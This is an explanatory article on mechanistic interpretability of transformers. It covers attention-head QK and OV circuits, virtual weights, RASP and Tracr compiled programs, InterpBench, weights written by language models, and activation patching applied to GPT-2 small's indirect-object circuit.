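# Mapping algorithms onto a transformer's weights and attention heads

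## What it means to find an algorithm in a transformer's weights

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, takes a piece of text and computes a score for every word or word fragment that could come next. Its weights, also called parameters, are numbers set during training that stay the same for every text, while its activations are the numbers it computes for a particular text. An algorithm is a list of steps that a person could follow, such as "find the earlier occurrence of this word and copy what followed it". Finding an algorithm in a transformer's weights means saying which parts of the network carry out each step and which weights make them do so, then showing that this account is right.

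This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the study of how a model computes its behaviour. Much of the vocabulary for transformers comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic that compares the task to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Researchers had already tried something similar on an image classifier called InceptionV1. Elhage and colleagues began with transformers of at most two layers and left out MLPs, one of the two main kinds of component, because they had made little progress with them. Their contribution was to use mathematics for reading models, though they did not present the mathematics itself as new. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026)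 reports that Anthropic's team has since moved some way from trying to take models fully apart towards research with a nearer use in safety.

### One token through a small transformer

Nicholas Turner, Jeffrey Wu and Joshua Batson trained a language model small enough to follow in full. They describe it in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), published in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online research series. The model has one layer and about 2.9 million weights. It has no bias terms or normalisation, so the arithmetic below is exact for it.

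The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments from a fixed vocabulary of 4,096. Suppose the text ends in "ACETYLCHOLIN". The last token is "IN", and the right continuation is "E".

The embedding matrix, W_E, has a column of 256 numbers for each token. The model takes the column for "IN" and adds a second vector of 256 numbers that encodes the token's position in the text. Each position has its own residual stream, a vector that every later part of the network reads from and adds to, and the sum is its starting value.

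Four attention heads come next. Each head compares the current position with itself and all earlier positions, and turns the comparisons into proportions that sum to one. It then combines transformed information from those positions in those proportions and adds the result to the residual stream.

Then the MLP multiplies the stream by a matrix to get 1,024 numbers, sets the negative ones to zero, multiplies by a second matrix to get back to 256, and adds the result to the stream as well. Each of the 1,024 units in the middle is a neuron. The MLP processes each position separately, so only attention can carry information from one position to another. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) starts from this distinction. Larger models repeat the attention and MLP steps many times (GPT-3 has 96 layers).

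Finally, the unembedding matrix, W_U, turns the 256 numbers into 4,096 logits, one score for each possible next token. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

Most of this model's weights, about 2.1 million, are in the embedding and unembedding. The MLP has two thirds of the other 790,000 or so, the same share that Elhage and colleagues give for standard transformers. An account that covers only attention heads therefore leaves out most of the weights between the embedding and unembedding.

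### Where a head attends and what it copies

Each head has four matrices. In the small model W_Q, W_K and W_V each turn 256 numbers into 64, and W_O turns 64 back into 256. Write x_i for the residual stream at position i. The head computes:

```
score(i, j) = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) / √64
A(i, j)     = exp(score(i, j)) / Σ_k exp(score(i, k)),   for k up to i
output(i)   = W_O Σ_j A(i, j) W_V x_j
```

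The 64 numbers W_Q x_i are the query of the current position, W_K x_j is the key of an earlier position, and W_V x_j is its value. A(i, j) is the attention pattern, the proportion in which position i draws on position j. A little algebra regroups the four matrices into two:

```
(W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) = x_iᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) x_j = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j
output(i)             = Σ_j A(i, j) (W_O W_V) x_j = Σ_j A(i, j) W_OV x_j
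```

W_QK is the head's QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. W_OV is its OV circuit, which determines what the head writes once it attends somewhere. (The word "circuit" also has a broader sense, a subset of the network's components and connections that is claimed to carry out one behaviour.) Running a model in this form would be impractically slow, as Elhage and colleagues point out, but the form is better for reading a model because the separate matrices are partly arbitrary. One could multiply W_Q by any invertible 64-by-64 matrix and undo the change in W_K, and every attention score would stay the same. W_V and W_O can be changed in the same way, and none of these changes affect the products W_QK and W_OV.

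The regrouping also separates the question of how a head computes its attention pattern from the question of what the head does once that pattern is fixed. Elhage and colleagues suggest a thought experiment in which one runs the model once, records every attention pattern, and then runs it again with the patterns frozen. In the second run, each head is a linear map, which one can study with ordinary matrix algebra. The patterns themselves are not linear, because under softmax a higher score for one position lowers the share of all the others.

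In a one-layer model, a head's input contains little more than the identity of tokens. Deeper in a network, the residual stream holds other information, which it helps to describe in terms of features, directions in activation space that represent recognisable properties. Chris Olah redescribed the two circuits in terms of features in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025). In a head that attends one position back, the OV circuit turns "this token is X" into "the previous token was X". In a copying head, it turns "this token is X" into "say X". Induction heads, which carry out the find-and-copy algorithm quoted at the start, rely on both transformations.

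### Sums of outputs and products of matrices

An attention layer adds one term per head to the residual stream. This is equivalent to the usual textbook description, in which the heads' results are concatenated and multiplied by one large output matrix, because that matrix can be split into one block per head. Each MLP adds its own term too, so the final residual stream is the embedding plus the outputs of all the heads and MLPs. Because the unembedding is linear, each logit is a sum of separate contributions from the embedding and each of these components.

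Turner and colleagues split the logits for ACETYLCHOLINE into three paths: the direct path from the current token and its position, the path through attention, and the path through the MLP. The direct path gives its highest score to " Mrs", the attention path to "ely", and the MLP path to "ATION". "E" has the highest total because all three paths give it a fairly high score, so a search for a single component that predicts "E" would not find one.

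Because components interact only by reading from and adding to the same vector, multiplying the matrices along a path also gives the direct effect of an early unit on a later one. These products are called virtual weights. On the direct path the product is W_U W_E, a 4,096 by 4,096 table whose entry for "IN" and "E" is the amount that the presence of "IN" adds directly to the logit of "E". For a head, W_U W_OV W_E gives the effect of attending to any token on the logit of any other. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same definition for features, multiplying the matrix by the directions of the earlier and later features.

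The multiplication has limits. One can multiply matrices up to an MLP's neurons and onwards from them, but not through them, because setting negative numbers to zero is not linear. Most transformers also normalise the residual stream before each component reads it. Elhage and colleagues fold nearly all of that step into the neighbouring matrices, but a scaling factor that depends on the input remains, which makes it hard to compare the sizes of paths through different layers. The tables also become very large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a single head's expanded OV table has 2.5 billion entries. Turner and colleagues replaced their MLP's neurons with 4,096 learned features before expanding, and went from 2.9 million weights to about 331 million virtual ones.

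A large entry in such a table can also mislead. The largest virtual weight from "IN" on the direct path goes to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight is part of the model's computation, but it isn't part of any algorithm that anyone would want to attribute to the model.

### Behaviour, algorithm and weights

One can describe the same event in a transformer at three levels, and an example from Elhage and colleagues shows how the levels differ. At the level of behaviour, suppose that a single head in a one-layer model makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at". A purely behavioural study covers only the inputs and outputs in a finite test set.

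At least two algorithms would lead a head to complete "keep in" with "mind" and "keep at" with "bay". The head might look up whole phrases, storing "keep in mind" as a unit. Or it might attend from "in" or "at" back to "keep", then raise the probability of both "mind" and "bay". Both algorithms give the same result on the two correct phrases.

The weights show which algorithm the head follows. The QK circuit uses the current token and the earlier one to set how much the head attends. The OV circuit takes only the earlier token, so what it writes after attending to "keep" cannot depend on whether the current token is "in" or "at". Elhage and colleagues compare this to writing a function f(a, b, c) as a product f₁(a, b) f₂(a, c), which rules out a genuine three-way interaction. The head must therefore follow the two-step algorithm, which also makes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely.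 They report that errors of this kind are common in the heads they examined. A behavioural test would also show the errors, but only if someone thought to try those phrases, and a researcher can learn from the weights which phrases to try.

### Four claims of rising strength

When someone announces that a head "does" something, the announcement can mean any of four things, and each asks for evidence that the weaker ones do not:

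1. Importance: this head matters for the task.
2. Role: this head carries out this step of the algorithm.
3. Weights: these weights are why it does so.
4. Generality: this holds on all inputs.

Attention patterns alone don't show even whether a head is important. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces how researchers learned this. In 2019, Jain and Wallace showed that attention patterns very different from the learned ones could give identical predictions. The same year, Michel and colleagues switched off the 144 heads of the language model BERT one at a time. Switching off most heads individually made little difference, and the heads with the strongest attention were not always the ones that mattered. Measuring importance therefore requires an intervention, usually ablation, which replaces a head's contribution with zero or its average.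 But if two heads do the same job, ablating either one alone changes little, so both look unimportant.

A head can matter even if no one knows what it does. To claim that it has a particular role, researchers name the step it performs before testing it and predict how its output will change when its input changes. In the "keep" example, replacing "keep" with an unrelated verb should remove the head's push towards "mind", while replacing some other word in the sentence should leave that push roughly unchanged. These results would support the claimed role, at least for the kind of sentence tested, but would not show where in the head's matrices the role comes from.

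Supporting the weights claim requires finding the entries in the QK and OV circuits and showing that they are large enough to produce the model's actual attention and logits. The "utions" example shows that reading the weights is not enough, so Turner and colleagues also measured how much the model's loss (its prediction error on real text) changes on average when they remove a virtual weight. A weight's size did not reliably indicate its effect, whether the weight was large or small. The largest weights of one feature for Chinese text, however, point to the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and those weights do help. Small entries also need careful interpretation, since a head's weight may be near zero simply because another head already performs the same function.

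Generality is the hardest of the four to achieve, and most published results do not achieve it. According to *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a circuit accounts for what weights do "in service of one task", and the same weights may do something else on other text. No finite set of prompts can establish a claim about all inputs, though one prompt can refute it. The weights are the natural place to look for such a claim because they are the same on every input, but entries like the one for "utions" make this difficult. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) regard such entries as a central obstacle to moving from explaining single examples to reading a model as a whole.

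A fully general account is nearly possible in only one setting, a one-layer transformer without an MLP. The direct path and the heads' expanded QK and OV tables are the entire model, so an account of them covers every input. Elhage and colleagues say that they understand such a model as one understands a giant linear regression or a large database. No algorithmic mystery remains, but the model still contains far too much for anyone to hold in mind. For anything larger, a realistic claim is limited to a stated domain, such as all prompts of a certain form, and the evidence has to cover that domain.

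### Why steps and heads need not match

Training does not require each step of an algorithm to have its own head. A head can do one job on legal text and another on code, which a researcher will miss without looking across the full range of data. The tool in Luger, Kamath and colleagues' *HeadVis* (2026) allows this. One job can also be spread over several heads, in which case a researcher has to split the weights into units other than heads.

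A component that does several unrelated jobs is polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model packs more features or computations into a space than it has dimensions, so that they overlap. In large models this is still a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress, and polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition. In the small model, the table W_U W_E has 16.8 million entries, but they all come from the 2.1 million weights of the two matrices, by way of 256 dimensions. Training therefore cannot set each entry independently. When it makes a useful entry larger, others change too, and Turner and colleagues see the weight from "IN" to "utions" as a by-product of this kind. They call it an interference weight, meaning a virtual weight that exists because of shared space and is irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions. The shortage of dimensions is greater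 in deep models. Elhage and colleagues calculate that at layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream by about a hundred to one, as do the neurons in later layers.

Researchers disagree about how badly this affects MLP neurons. In October 2026 Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition had been the wrong explanation for the confusing neurons of InceptionV1, and that ordinary improvements in architecture make 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that neurons add two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in about 1 per cent of sampled cases or fewer, though a neuron could still do different jobs at different times. In reply to Cammarata, inneratom-ai (2026),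 in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models and found that bigger ones need a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a larger number, about twenty times as many in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest. Neurons may well be more readable than most researchers believed in 2022, which would make the MLP steps of an algorithm easier to name. It would not remove interference from virtual weights, which have to cross the residual stream whatever the neurons are like, even on a path such as the one from "IN" to "utions" that passes through no neurons.

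## Writing the algorithm down precisely enough to test

The claim that a head "tracks names" is too vague to check against the head's matrices, because it doesn't specify what the QK and OV circuits would contain if it were true. The head might record which names have appeared, where the latest one was, or whether a name has appeared twice, and each of these would need different weights. The claim also rules out very little, since it fits nearly any head that attends to names on some text.

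A testable description of the algorithm names its variables and gives the operation that computes each one. Each variable has a definite value on every input in the stated domain. The description also includes an alignment map, which assigns each variable to a part of the network, such as the output of a particular head.

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) uses a short account of this kind for a task in which a model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went out, John gave the keys to" with "Mary". One head outputs the position where a repeated token first appeared, or −1 if no token repeats. A second head passes the repeated name to a third, which raises the logits of all the other names. The −1 specifies what the first head should do when there is no repeat, which the description "tracks names" leaves open.

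One can draw this account as a causal graph, with a node for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable depends on another. Many different operations fit the same arrows, so the graph also needs to specify the operation at each node. A program contains the same graph and can be run on new inputs, which makes it easy to find where its output differs from the network's. But someone has to write the program, and nobody can write one for everything a language model does.

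### A programming language shaped like a transformer

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduces RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a language whose operations correspond to things a transformer can do. Every variable is a sequence with one value per token position. The variables `tokens` and `indices` come with the input and correspond to the embeddings. Arithmetic and comparisons at a single position correspond to the MLP.

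In RASP, only one pair of operations, `select` and `aggregate`, moves information between positions. `select` compares the query at each position with the key at every position and returns a grid of true and false values that marks which positions each one draws on. `aggregate` takes that grid and a sequence of values, and averages the selected values in each row. The grid corresponds to an attention pattern, and the two operations together correspond to a head. RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

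The original RASP lets each position use information from later positions as well as earlier ones, which a language model cannot do. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) therefore uses a causal version for language models. The example below needs the original.

### Reversing a four-token input

This is the program of Weiss and colleagues for reversing a sequence, with its intermediate steps written out:

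```
length  = 1 / aggregate(select(1, 1, ==), indicator(indices == 0))
target  = length - indices - 1
flip    = select(indices, target, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

Let the input be the four tokens s, t, o, p. The first line selects every position and averages the values 1, 0, 0, 0, which gives 1/4, so `length` is 4 everywhere. The second line computes the index that each position should copy from:

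| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | s | t | o | p |
| Target | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Output | p | o | t | s |

The third line marks the places where an index equals a target, with a row for each position that is asking and a column for each position it might copy from:

```
              s  t  o  p
position 0  [ 0  0  0  1 ]
position 1  [ 0  0  1  0 ]
position 2  [ 0  1  0  0 ]
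position 3  [ 1  0  0  0 ]
```

Each row selects a single token, so `aggregate` copies that token, and the output is p, o, t, s.

The alignment map follows from the order of the steps. A head in the first layer computes the average of 1/4, and the MLP after it computes `length` and `target`. A head in the second layer has `flip` as its attention pattern and `reverse` as its output. The second head cannot be in the first layer because its query depends on the first head's result.

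### The matrices that the reversing head needs

The last two lines of the program also determine what the second head's weights must do. Suppose that the residual stream has a separate direction for each value of each variable, all at right angles and of length one. Let p_m stand for "this is position m", t_m for "the target is m", u_v for "the token here is v" and o_v for "the output here is v". Then the head needs

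```
W_QK = c (t₀p₀ᵀ + t₁p₁ᵀ + t₂p₂ᵀ + t₃p₃ᵀ)
W_OV = Σ_v o_v u_vᵀ
```

With this W_QK, the score x_iᵀ W_QK x_j is c when position j is the target of position i, and zero otherwise. Here c includes the usual division by a square root. The number c has to be large because softmax never gives a position a share of exactly zero. With c = 1 the target position gets only 48 per cent of the attention, and with c = 10 it gets more than 99.9 per cent.

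The zero entries in W_QK and W_OV are also predictions. W_QK contains no token directions, so the head must attend in the same way on every four-token input. W_OV reads no position directions, so what the head writes when it attends to a token cannot depend on that token's position. If a trained head had large entries in either place, it would be doing something the program leaves out.

### What training finds instead

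Weiss and colleagues trained transformers on reversal and several other tasks. The reversal models averaged 99.9 per cent accuracy with the two layers that the program requires. With one layer, their accuracy fell to 23.1 per cent, or 41.2 per cent if the layer had twice as many heads.

The program for sorting also calls for two layers, but a single layer reached 99.0 per cent accuracy. Its attention was fairly uniform, and the model had apparently learned to count how often each token of a small alphabet occurred. A program that solves a task shows that a transformer of a certain size can do it, but a trained model may do it another way.

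Even in the reversing model, only part of the program matched. The second-layer head attended as `flip` specifies. The first-layer head should have attended evenly to the whole input, but it favoured the last position, presumably because that position's index also determines the length. The model's test accuracy was 99.99 per cent, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the mismatch. Weiss and colleagues could see it because the program has a separate step for `length`. But they compared attention patterns by eye, which is weak evidence even for the step that did match.

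### Compiling programs into weights

RASP, as Weiss and colleagues defined it, predicts how many layers and heads a program needs, but not the weights. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that produces them. The compiler turns the program into a graph and works out a set of values that each variable might take. It replaces each operation that acts on a single position with an MLP, often one that works as a lookup table. It replaces each pair of `select` and `aggregate` with a head, where `select` determines W_QK and `aggregate` determines W_OV. It then assigns these pieces to layers, reserves separate directions in the residual stream for each variable, and factors W_QK and W_OV into the head's usual four matrices.

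The head's W_QK has nearly the form given above, with c set to 100 by default. The difference handles rows of a RASP grid that select nothing, since softmax makes a head's attention sum to one even then. Tracr puts a special token at the start of the input and can give it a score of 50, between the 100 of a selected token and the zero of the rest. The head then attends to the start token only when no other token is selected.

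Because the compiler placed every variable, researchers know the correct alignment map in advance. They can run an interpretability method on the compiled model and check its result against that map, which is impossible with an ordinary language model.

Compiled models are far tidier than trained ones. Lindner and colleagues compiled a program that computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". Its residual stream has 14 dimensions, each with a known label, and nearly all weights in such models are zero. By contrast, the small language model of Turner and colleagues has far more tokens than dimensions. A method that reads the residual stream one dimension at a time could work perfectly on the compiled model and fail on the trained one. Lindner and colleagues therefore treat success on compiled models as a minimum requirement.

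They also tried to make compiled models more realistic by training one matrix that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions, with all other weights frozen. The "x" program still worked in 6 dimensions. A sorting program stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs no longer matched the original's (their cosine similarity was about 0.8, where 1 means the vectors point the same way). The compiled model had a separate direction for each possible target position, while the compressed model seemed to store the target position as a single number. The algorithm may well have been the same, but the compiler's map no longer described where and how the model stored the target position.

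### Trained models with a known circuit

Gupta and colleagues trained ordinary transformers to follow a known program. They assigned each head of a compiled model to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of a new model, and each MLP to the MLP of that layer. They then trained the new model to respond as the compiled one does to interchange interventions, which replace the value of the same variable in both models.

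This alone was not enough. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2 and the map covers one of a network's three nodes. The network can give the right answer every time, and the mapped node can respond correctly to every swap, while the other two nodes still affect the output. Gupta and colleagues found this in their trained models, so they added a second penalty, which applied whenever swapping the value of a part outside the map changed the output. In practice, an alignment map therefore also implies that the parts it omits don't affect the output.

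The resulting collection, InterpBench, has 86 small models whose weights look much more like those of normally trained transformers. Gupta and colleagues used 16 of them to compare methods that search for circuits automatically. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly outperformed subnetwork probing, which learns which parts can be masked out. An earlier comparison on circuits people had found by hand showed no clear difference between the two.

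The same ranking may not hold for language models. The InterpBench models had very small gradients, possibly because Gupta and colleagues trained them until they passed every intervention test, and the small gradients may have put subnetwork probing and other gradient-based methods at a disadvantage. Setting parts outside the map to zero also affected the output, though setting them to their average value did not. Either the known circuits are not quite complete or, as many in the field already believe, setting parts to zero is an unreliable test. Each model also has only one algorithm, and too few features to study superposition.

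Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on InterpBench will not give faithful results on the largest models either. Lindner and colleagues are more cautious about compiled models, since some methods might rely on properties that only real models have. Their caution seems reasonable for InterpBench too, given the small gradients.

### Language models that write the weights

*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh et al., November 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra could write the weights of small game-playing networks directly, without training them, a method it called weight-space programming. The method needs neither RASP nor a compiler, but the results are much like compiled programs. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey et al., 2026) found that only 815 of the 20,486 weights in Astra's network for the game Breakout were nonzero. Two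 language models each translated those weights back into Python without running the network, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. On handwritten digits, where there is no obvious program to write, Astra's networks averaged about 50 per cent accuracy, compared with 97 per cent for a trained network of the same shape.

Those networks are not transformers. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 write transformers for 13 algorithmic tasks, revising each one after seeing its score. Every run ended with 100 per cent accuracy on 2,000 new examples. In one task, similar to the reversal above, the model reads `cat_dog_pig=` and has to continue with `pig_dog_cat`.

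The hand-built model for it has one attention head and no MLP. Each position's key is its own number, counting from one, and its query is the number of the position to copy next. If the model has already written i characters, the query is 9 + i − 8⌊i/4⌋, where ⌊i/4⌋ is i/4 rounded down. After `pig_`, i is 4 and the query is 5, the position of the "d" in "dog". The head scores each position by minus the squared distance between query and key, and copies from the best one. (It takes the single best position outright, where an ordinary head would use softmax.)

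After `pig`, the query is 12, the position of the equals sign. The weights map the equals sign to an underscore, so the first underscore in the answer comes from that position. The model never copies the first underscore in the prompt, and changing it would not change the answer. This follows directly from the written-out algorithm but would be hard to guess from watching the model reverse words.

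The variables are the same as in the RASP program (a position, a target and a token), but here each one is a single number. The score −(q − k)² equals 2qk − k² − q², and the −q² term is the same for every key, so it does not affect which key is selected. An ordinary head would therefore need one entry in W_QK that multiplies the target by the position and another that depends on the key's position alone. The four-term W_QK above is very different, although both select the position whose number equals the target. An alignment map therefore has to specify how the network encodes a variable as well as where.

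Mehta and colleagues also tested whether prose could be precise enough. They had Opus 5.5 describe each model in at most 200 words, then gave only the task and that description to a fresh session, which wrote the weights again. All the rebuilt algorithmic models scored 100 per cent, but so did models written without a description, so the scores don't show whether the descriptions were precise enough. Model size is better evidence. The rebuilt models had on average 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals, compared with 2,043 times as many for those written without a description. The word-reversal description includes the formula for the query, so the prose names its variables and operations, unlike a phrase such as "tracks names".

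Hand-written weights differ from trained weights as much as compiled weights do. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) examined 21 transformers that language models had written for language tasks. In these, 99 per cent of the parameters were exactly zero, and most of the rest were small integers or powers of two. The paper's own hand-written game networks lost most of their success after one ordinary training update. Training may also miss solutions that people can write. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) could write a program into their specially restricted transformers that reverses sequences of any length, but training did not find it.

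Goworek and colleagues saw a similar gap when they asked Astra to read networks they had trained on three new games. Astra could locate things on the board from the weights, which a simple heatmap also shows, but it mostly missed how the games worked, such as what each action did.

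## Finding which heads carry a behaviour

The language model GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Someone who has written down an algorithm for one of the model's behaviours still has to find which heads carry out the steps. Reading every head's matrices would take a long time, and most of what they contain is unrelated to the behaviour. Researchers therefore usually narrow the search first by changing one component's activation at a time and measuring how much the output changes.

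### From a behaviour to a score for each head

The behaviour should be predicting one next token that the model usually gets right. For example, GPT-2 small does well on the InterpBench task of completing a sentence such as "After Mary and John reached the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

The researcher then writes pairs of prompts that differ only in the fact the model has to use. Here that fact is who gives the drink, so the partner prompt ends in "Mary gave a drink to" and its right answer is "John". Both prompts have the same number of tokens, with everything else in the same place. A head that responds only to the grammar or to the store has almost the same activation on both, so swapping it between them barely changes the model's output.

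The usual metric is the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It is unaffected by components that raise both logits equally, and it detects small shifts towards one name that a count of correct answers would miss.

Activation patching takes three runs, as Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. A clean run on the first prompt and a corrupted run on its partner store all the activations. In the third run, the researcher swaps in one head's activation from the other prompt and lets everything after it recompute. Noising puts a corrupted value into the clean run, and denoising puts a clean value into the corrupted run. With Y for the logit difference:

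```
noising effect   = Y(clean) − Y(clean, with this head's corrupted value)
denoising effect = Y(corrupted, with this head's clean value) − Y(corrupted)
```

Suppose Y is 4 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one, a gap of 6. If noising a head lowers Y from 4 to 2.5, the effect is 1.5, and dividing by the gap gives a score of 0.25. If denoising the same head raises Y from −2 to 1, the effect is 3 and the score is 0.5.

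The two scores can disagree completely when heads interact. Take the same two values of Y and a model in which only two heads respond to who gives the drink:

| | Noising one head | Denoising one head |
|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | 4 stays at 4, score 0 | −2 rises to 4, score 1 |
| The model needs both heads | 4 falls to −2, score 1 | −2 stays at −2, score 0 |

Noising tests whether the behaviour depends on a head, and denoising tests whether restoring the head is enough to recover the behaviour. A head that matters can score zero on either test, so both are worth running.

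Patching a head affects the output both directly and through later heads, and the result combines the two effects. Once researchers know which heads matter, they patch the paths between them, changing what one head passes to another while the rest of the model receives the original values.

### What to put in a head's place

Resampling ablation replaces an activation with its value from another prompt. This keeps each activation at a value the model produces, but it measures only the effect of what differs between the two prompts. It also brings in information from the other prompt, which may push the model towards a wrong answer instead of just removing the information that supports the right one.

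Zero ablation depends on the assumption that an output of zero is neutral, which is often false because later components may rely on the head's average output as a constant.

Mean ablation preserves the constant part of a head's output by replacing the output with its average over a set of prompts. This assumes that the average contains nothing the task needs, which depends on the prompts. If every prompt repeats a name, the average still encodes that a name was repeated, and the ablation removes too little.

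### How GPT-2 small finds the indirect object

The standard example of the whole procedure is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. It studies sentences like the one about Mary and John, a task known as indirect object identification. The prompts were built from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time, with an average difference of 3.56.

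The task can be solved in three steps: find all the names so far, remove any that occur twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits to look for heads that carry out these steps. They made corrupted prompts by replacing the names with three unrelated ones, so that no name repeated. They also used these prompts for mean ablation, averaging activations within each template to keep the grammar intact.

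Their technique for following a path from one head to a receiver, path patching, works like this:

1. Run the original and the corrupted prompt and store the activations.
2. Run the original prompt again, with the sending head at its corrupted value and all other heads frozen at their original values. MLPs recompute.
3. Record what the receiver would compute from this.
4. Run the original prompt once more, with the receiver set to the recorded value and everything after it free to recompute.

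The freezing blocks every route that passes through another head. If the logit difference falls in the last run, the direct path mattered.

With the logits as the receiver, patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the first number is the layer, counting from zero) caused a large fall in the logit difference between the two names. These "name movers" attend from the end of the sentence to "Mary". Patching two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, had the opposite effect, because they lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues guessed that this hedging limits the model's loss when it is wrong.

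When Wang and colleagues used the name movers' queries as the receiver, four heads in layers 7 and 8 stood out. These heads attend from the end of the sentence to the second "John", and patching them made the name movers attend more to the first "John". The researchers called the four heads S-inhibition heads, where S is the subject, "John". Tracing back one more step, they found heads that act at the second "John" and detect that the name has occurred before.

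| Class | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Record at the token after the first "John" that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and write its position |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Detect the same repeat through the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
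| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | Eight heads in layers 9 to 11 | Mostly copy names once the name movers are gone |

Wang and colleagues match duplicate-token heads to the first step of the algorithm, S-inhibition heads to the second and name movers to the third. The match is loose, because the first step requires a list of all the names and no class of heads makes one. The heads assigned to that step detect repeats.

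What the S-inhibition heads pass on is more surprising. It could be the name "John", or it could be the place where "John" first stood. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from prompts in which only the name or only the position pointed the other way. Reversing the name lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77, and reversing the position lowered it to −0.99. The results roughly fit

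```
logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name
```

where each variable is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the reversed one, and the name variable is 0 for an unrelated name. The model relies mostly on a pointer to a place in the sentence. Adding words at the start of the sentence made no difference, so the pointer is probably relative, something like "so many tokens back".

### How good the evidence is

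Only the last of the three steps has evidence from the weights. Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name, after the first MLP, and multiplied it by a name mover's W_OV and the unembedding. This gives the logits the head would produce if it attended only to that name. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. For the negative name movers, the figure was 98 per cent when the sign of W_OV was reversed.

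The evidence for the earlier steps comes from patching and from observing the heads as the model runs. On sequences of random tokens, duplicate-token heads attended to earlier copies of the current token, and the two main induction heads behaved as induction heads should. This is evidence that the heads play the same roles outside the task, but Wang and colleagues say they did not have time to check whether the heads' weight matrices fit those roles. For a duplicate-token head, W_QK should match each token with itself and W_OV should copy positions. They also couldn't explain why S-inhibition heads attend where they do, and they did not examine the MLPs closely, though the model failed the task when they removed every MLP after the first layer.

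Three criteria apply to the circuit as a whole. Let F be the average logit difference, M the model and C the circuit. Running C means running M with every head outside C mean-ablated.

**Faithfulness** asks that F(C) be close to F(M). The gap was 0.46, so the circuit recovered 87 per cent of the model's logit difference.

**Completeness** means that the circuit and the full model still perform similarly after the same heads are removed from both. If a model has two copies of a mechanism and either one is enough, a circuit with one copy is faithful but incomplete, because removing that copy breaks the circuit but not the model. Wang and colleagues found that their 26-head circuit stayed close to the model when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes. But when they searched for the sets that produced the largest gaps, they found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87 per cent of the original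 logit difference.

**Minimality** requires every head to affect the result, at least when some set of other heads has been removed. Removing each head in this way changed the logit difference by at least 1 per cent of its original value.

Faithfulness was the least informative of the three criteria. A simpler circuit of 13 heads had a gap of 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, but it failed completeness tests that the full circuit passed. It lacked the backup name movers, which take over so well that removing all three name movers from the model lowers the logit difference by just 5 per cent.

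The account also implies that repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors, since the model is supposed to find the answer by detecting a repeated name. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" made the model prefer the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent when the extra sentence was about "John". Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

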